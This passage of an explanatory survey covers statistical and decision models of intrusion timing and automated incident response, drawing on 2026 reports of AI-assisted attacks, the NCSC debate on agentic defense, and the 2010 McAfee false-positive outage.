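Early support for this came from experiments in which students attacked a computer system. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, divided the attackers' work into a learning phase, a standard attack phase and an innovative phase. They expected few breaches in the learning phase, and put any that did occur down to luck. They expected most breaches in the standard phase and few in the innovative phase, presumably because the attackers would have used up the familiar methods by then. Within the standard phase, the times between breaches fitted an exponential distribution.

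This result supports a narrower assumption than most models make. If the chance of success per hour is low, then high, then low again, no single exponential distribution describes the whole attack. A designer can give each phase its own state, but the defender would then have to infer the attacker's current phase from alerts.

A much larger data set supports the opposite conclusion. Holm's 2014 paper, *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System*, analyzed the intrusions detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. A log-normal distribution fitted the times between intrusions significantly better than an exponential one, and a Pareto distribution did better for the time to the first intrusion. The log-normal and Pareto distributions both allow for many short intervals and a few extremely long ones. The time between intrusions on the same computer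 also tended to shorten as the number of intrusions grew.

An invented example shows how a poor fit affects a Markov model. Suppose intrusions on a machine average 100 days apart, but the intervals are log-normal and half are shorter than two weeks.

| Time since the last intrusion | Chance of another within ten days, exponential model | Chance of another within ten days, log-normal intervals |
|---|---|---|
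| None | 9.5% | 44% |
| 100 days | 9.5% | 7% |
| One year | 9.5% | 3% |

The exponential model underestimates the chance of an attack just after a clean-up and overestimates it after a quiet year. The error is tolerable for a defender who responds to alerts, because the chance of an attack differs by a factor of about 16 between the first row and the last, which changes the response by about one alert with the detector from the earlier examples. The error matters more in deciding what to do after a reset. Kreidl's model assumes that a newly restored machine is no more exposed than one that has never been attacked, so it gives no reason to close the weakness before putting the machine back into service. Adding a "recently restored" state would correct this.

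Pooling data from different machines can also make exponential timing appear to fit worse than it does for each machine. Suppose half of a company's machines suffer their first intrusion after two days on average and the other half after 198 days, and the timing for each machine is memoryless. The overall average is again 100 days, but 52 percent of first intrusions occur within ten days, compared with the 9.5 percent that a single exponential distribution would give. Using a separate rate for each type of machine corrects this and preserves the Markov property. A good log-normal or Pareto fit to pooled data can't by itself show whether the timing on individual machines is non-exponential or the machines just have different rates.

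Two older works show how a designer might drop exponential timing. *Intrusion process modeling for security quantification* builds a semi-Markov model in which the time spent in each phase of an attack is uniformly distributed, which is also an assumption. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* uses phase-type assumptions, which break a step into several exponential stages. Four stages averaging 2.5 seconds each have the same mean as a single ten-second exponential step, but half the standard deviation. This suits a download of known size, but it raises the number of states for the worm's four steps from four to 16. Heavy-tailed data like Holm's need a different arrangement, in which the attacker takes either a fast route or a slow one.

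The thesis also suggests measuring an attack by the attacker's effort, which depends on education, skill and experience, among other things. That would explain some of the differences between data sets, but a defender's model uses clock time and the defender can't see effort. Effort per day also varies between attackers, since software that runs through the night puts in far more than a student does.

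### When the attack rate changes

Reports from autumn 2026 cast doubt on stationarity, the assumption that probabilities do not change over time. On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record number of software patches. Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. The attackers were using what the agency calls agentic offensive frameworks, programs that search for weaknesses and exploit them largely by themselves, and that were written for authorized security tests.

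Companies in Japan must report leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering them. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the commission received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorized access a month from April to June and 830 in the first 16 days of October, about eight times as many per day. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 reports for the whole of September, so most of the rise came within a few weeks.

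However, the number of reports differs from the number of attacks. The count leaves out financial and telecommunications firms, failed attempts, and intrusions that nobody has noticed. The October reports may concern break-ins from months before. One attack on a cloud provider can also produce a report from each of its customers. *Data breaches via outsourced services surge in Japan* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) describes a survey that found a surge in such breaches, through suppliers such as email distribution services. The attack never touches the customers' own networks, so their detectors don't register it, and a model whose states cover only their own machines cannot represent it.

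Even if the risk to each company did rise eightfold, a defender who tracks a belief about whether an attack is under way would cope fairly well. With the detector from the earlier examples, an eightfold error in the start probability shifts that belief by slightly less than one alert does. The defender could also learn the new rate. A company that normally sees one attack a month would need about ten days, on average, for the evidence of an eightfold rise to reach odds of 20 to 1, and a company that sees one a year would need almost four months.

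Attack speed is a bigger problem. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals. In an MDP, this means the cost of a breach stays about the same but the attack moves through its states more quickly. The defender in the earlier example reads its sensors every 30 seconds and acts at a belief of 85 percent. If a step of the attack takes ten minutes, the defender gets 20 readings and acts in time in at least 96 percent of cases. If the step takes two minutes, it gets four readings and acts only if at least three of them are alerts, which happens 48 percent of the time. It then misses most attacks, even with a good detector, because the time step in its model is too long.

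The observation model has changed as well. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the new frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, but that the NCSC warns this may not last. Suppose a designer refits the detector to the noisy attacks, and it fires in 90 percent of steps under attack and 5 percent of safe ones. The attackers then switch to a quieter framework that triggers it in only 30 percent of steps. A step without an alert is now only weak evidence of safety, but the outdated model still divides the odds of an attack by more than nine after each one. On average, the belief that an attack is under way falls during an attack, although it would rise with the correct rates. Fresh data can therefore leave a defender worse off than old data if it reflects a temporary habit of the attackers.

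### What security teams know about false alarms

Security operations centers, the teams that watch an organization's alerts, seldom know the detection rate or false-alarm rate that an observation model needs. They usually have only an impression of how many alerts were worth their time.

*99% False Positives*, a 2022 interview study by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, takes its title from analysts' view of their tools. Many of the alerts the analysts complained about were what the study calls benign triggers. The detector had correctly recognized the behavior it was looking for, but the behavior was legitimate, as when an administrator runs a scan. A more accurate detector would not remove these alerts. The defender needs to know who is allowed to do what, and that information belongs in the state.

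The share of alerts that are false is also a poor measure of the detector, because it depends on how rare attacks are, as Axelsson argued. With the detector from the earlier examples, 99 percent of alerts are false if about one step in 1,200 belongs to an attack. A detector with a hundredth of the false-alarm rate would produce the same share if one step in 119,000 belonged to an attack. A designer therefore can't use this share alone to work out the false-alarm rate, which the belief update requires.

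Missed attacks are even harder to count, since analysts investigate only alerts. A working operations center can estimate how many it misses by staging attacks. SAIBERSOC (Allodi et al., 2020) generates synthetic attacks and injects them into the center's normal flow of data, so that its operators can measure how many the analysts detect and how long an investigation takes. The first experiment used real monitoring infrastructure, with 124 students as the analysts. This method measures the detection rate against a real background of users and backup jobs, which an emulated network lacks, but only for attacks that somebody thought to inject. It can't supply the probability that an attack starts, for the same reason that Kreidl and Frazier had to guess theirs.

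Records of past incidents help estimate another part of the model, the costs. *Designing Organizations for Cyber Security Resilience* (2016) examines 60,767 security incidents at one large organization over more than six years. Most needed only a routine reaction, but a few took orders of magnitude more work. The effort followed a power law with an exponent of about 1.5, so its variance would be infinite if nothing cut off the tail. The average effort for past incidents is a poor predictor of the effort the next one will take, because a single new case can shift the average substantially. The Japanese reports are similarly skewed. Of the 830 in October, 588 concerned fewer than 100,000 people each and four concerned more than ten million each.

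An MDP can use a heavy-tailed cost as long as its average exists, but the designer's estimate of that average may be far off. The same organization also gives some reason for optimism, since its distribution became less skewed over the years and it handled a rapidly growing number of incidents with a stable staff.

### How products contain an intruder

Nespoli and colleagues found that administrators still mostly responded to intrusions by hand, although vendors were working hard to add automated response to the systems that collect and correlate a company's alerts. This was difficult because the right response depended so much on the organization that each one needed practically its own strategy.

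Products have since settled on a small set of responses that make sense almost anywhere. For example, according to Microsoft's documentation, the automatic attack disruption feature in Microsoft Defender combines alerts from machines, accounts and email into a single incident. When its confidence that an attack is under way is high enough, it can disable a user's account or contain a machine by having other machines that run Defender block communication with it. Administrators can exclude particular accounts and machines from automatic action and can reverse an action afterwards.

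This closely resembles a threshold policy. The confidence score serves as the belief, and an exclusion works like an infinite penalty for using a response on certain machines. Exclusions protect the DNS server from the kind of mistake Lewandowski and colleagues described, but an attacker who learns which machines are excluded also learns where to hide.

The resemblance is limited because the public description does not set out hidden states, transition probabilities or a cost function, and it does not present the feature as the solution of an MDP or POMDP. A vendor could still compute its rules that way without disclosing it. None of the research systems in the earlier sections has a published record of defending an organization's live network.

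The vendor's choice of threshold matters because one setting may serve thousands of customers who stand to lose different amounts from a mistaken or delayed isolation. If waiting brought no new information, acting only at 99 percent certainty would be right when a mistaken isolation does 99 times as much harm as a correct one prevents. That ratio could be right for a hospital's medication system, but it is surely too high for most office laptops. Vendors probably err on the side of waiting, because they get blamed for an isolation that goes wrong and get little credit for one that stops an attack before anyone notices it.

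Vendors' claims about the results need the same caution. The promotional page for IEEE Computer Society's *Cybersecurity in the AI Era* (2026) advertises an account of how teams at companies including Microsoft and CrowdStrike use AI agents to isolate and patch threats "in hours instead of days". Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a survey by a company that sells automated defense, found that 87 percent of security professionals were seeing more AI-driven threats. A buyer would most want to know how often an automatic response was wrong, and neither figure measures that.

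### When the defense causes the outage

In April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee sent its customers a faulty update. The update caused the software to mistake svchost.exe, a file Windows needs to run, for a virus and quarantine it, as it was designed to do with viruses. Computers running a common version of Windows XP lost their network connections or restarted over and over.

A model of a single server would count this as one false response, but the damage came from the number of computers that made the same error at once. Suppose a company has 10,000 computers, and each wrongly disables itself once every 10,000 days on average. If the errors are independent, about one computer fails each day, and the help desk can deal with it. If the errors all come from the same update, all 10,000 computers fail on the same day about once every 27 years. The expected number of failures is the same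 in both cases, and so is the expected cost in any model that adds up costs machine by machine.

In the models in earlier sections, dependent alerts led to false beliefs. Here the responses were dependent because all the computers had the same faulty rule, so better belief tracking on each one would not have helped. A cap on how many machines the system may isolate in an hour would have limited the damage, but it would also weaken the defense against a real worm, the one attack that infects 10,000 computers in a morning.

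### Who answers for a wrong response

*One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), by Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, sets out the NCSC's objections to handing over such decisions. Chismon starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones are political. An attacker's program can detect whether it has succeeded, because the exploit works or the malware contacts the attacker's server. Defense often has no clear sign of success. It also takes place on the live system, where a patch may take down the remote-access service or a firewall rule may break part of the business.

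According to Martin's September article, Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it. Chismon adds that some board members would be about as upset by a defensive mistake that stopped the company's computers as by an attack, and that they can complain to the defender but not to the attacker.

The first half of this argument is a serious problem for reinforcement learning. A simulator computes the agent's reward from the true state of the network. On a live network nobody knows the true state, so the agent can't tell whether a quiet day resulted from its own actions or from the absence of an attack. This is less of a problem for a planner with a fixed model, which doesn't need feedback to choose a response, although its owner still needs feedback to find out whether the model is any good.

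The demand for accountability is harder to fit into any of the models. An MDP assigns the same cost to two outages of equal length, whoever caused them. If a company's board punishes outages caused by the defender more heavily than those caused by an attacker, the designer can raise the maintenance cost to match, but the system will then tolerate more intrusions than the company's customers would want.

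Chismon recommends starting automation with low-risk work, such as summarizing threat reports for analysts, and offers five tests for anything more ambitious: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Joint guidance from the NCSC and foreign partners, which New Business summarizes, likewise advises organizations to start small and use agents only for low-risk tasks. Most of Chismon's tests correspond to quantities in an MDP. Reach, impact and criticality enter the cost of a response, and predictability concerns how well the designer knows the model's transition probabilities. Reversibility has no obvious place in several of the models described earlier. For example, Hammar and Stadler's stopping problem treats the last action as final.

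### The case for acting before a person can

In July 2026 the same agency announced Cyber Shield, a planned national defense whose "blue" agents would, according to Futurescot, detect and contain breaches and fix problems automatically. Computer Weekly adds that they would not necessarily need human intervention. The agency wants to automate because defenders have less time to respond. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* quotes its view that AI has cut some of an attacker's preparatory work from weeks to minutes.

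On 1 December the agency called for a response to what it described as a step change in AI's offensive ability, after two models solved the hardest hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the agency's advice includes installing patches within hours. Patches installed that quickly have had little testing, so following this advice means accepting some of the risk that Chismon described in September.

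The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Chismon's article is about what organizations can rely on now, and it calls safe autonomous action an unsolved problem that Cyber Shield's research is meant to address. The cautious argument is also incomplete, because leaving a compromised machine connected while a person decides what to do is itself a decision about a live system, and it also affects customers.

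Reversible responses are a compromise between the two. Suppose a person needs ten minutes to review an alert and always reaches the right answer. The system can isolate the machine at once and let the reviewer undo it, or leave the machine connected until the review is over. If the system's belief that there is an intruder is 85 percent, isolating first carries a 15 percent chance of ten minutes' needless downtime, while waiting carries an 85 percent chance of leaving an intruder inside for ten more minutes. Isolating first is better unless a minute of downtime does more than 5.7 times as much harm as a minute of intrusion. At a belief of 20 percent, it is better only if a minute of downtime does less than a quarter as much harm as a minute of intrusion.

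The first condition is easy to meet for an office laptop but may not be for a payment system, and the calculation doesn't apply to a response that nobody can undo. TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses* goes much further and argues that agents can handle everything from identification to remediation. But remediation includes deleting files and changing configurations, and ten minutes of review afterwards may be too late for those actions.

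The arithmetic also depends on a reviewer being available within ten minutes. If an attack starts at three in the morning and the reviewer arrives at eight, a wrong isolation or an uncontained intrusion lasts five hours. The ratio stays the same, but the potential harm is 30 times greater, so a company may reasonably pay for a night shift before it pays for a better response policy.

### What would have happened otherwise

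None of the field data directly shows how much an automatic response helps, because once a system has isolated a machine, nobody can observe what the intruder would have done there. Some intruders would have encrypted every file, and others would have found nothing of interest and left. A vendor that isolates 100 machines with intruders on them can truthfully report 100 attacks interrupted, even if only 12 would have caused any harm.

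Comparing incidents that software handled with incidents that people handled doesn't solve the problem. The software acts when the evidence is clearest and leaves analysts the confusing cases, which would take longer and end worse whoever handled them. Before-and-after comparisons have the problem that Japan's figures illustrate. A company that switched on automatic containment in September 2026 might well have suffered more breaches in October than in August, even if the product prevented most of the breaches that would otherwise have occurred.

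Random assignment would avoid this problem. For medium-confidence alerts where experts disagree about the best response, a vendor could randomly choose whether the system isolates the machine at once or asks an analyst first. To detect a fall in harmful outcomes from 10 percent to 5 percent at the usual standards of evidence, it would need about 430 genuine intrusions in each group. Few companies see that many, but a large vendor does. The vendor would need its customers' consent, and some would refuse because random assignment could give an intruder ten more minutes. Injecting staged attacks, as SAIBERSOC does, avoids that objection, but the attacker then follows a script.

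The vendors that could run such a trial also own the data. Wentworth quotes Edwards, who worked on a study of public breach records, as saying that much of what people know about security "relies on private data and opaque analysis methods". Figures for how quickly products isolate machines are easy to find, but a designer who wants the probability that isolating a machine ends an attack will probably have to guess.
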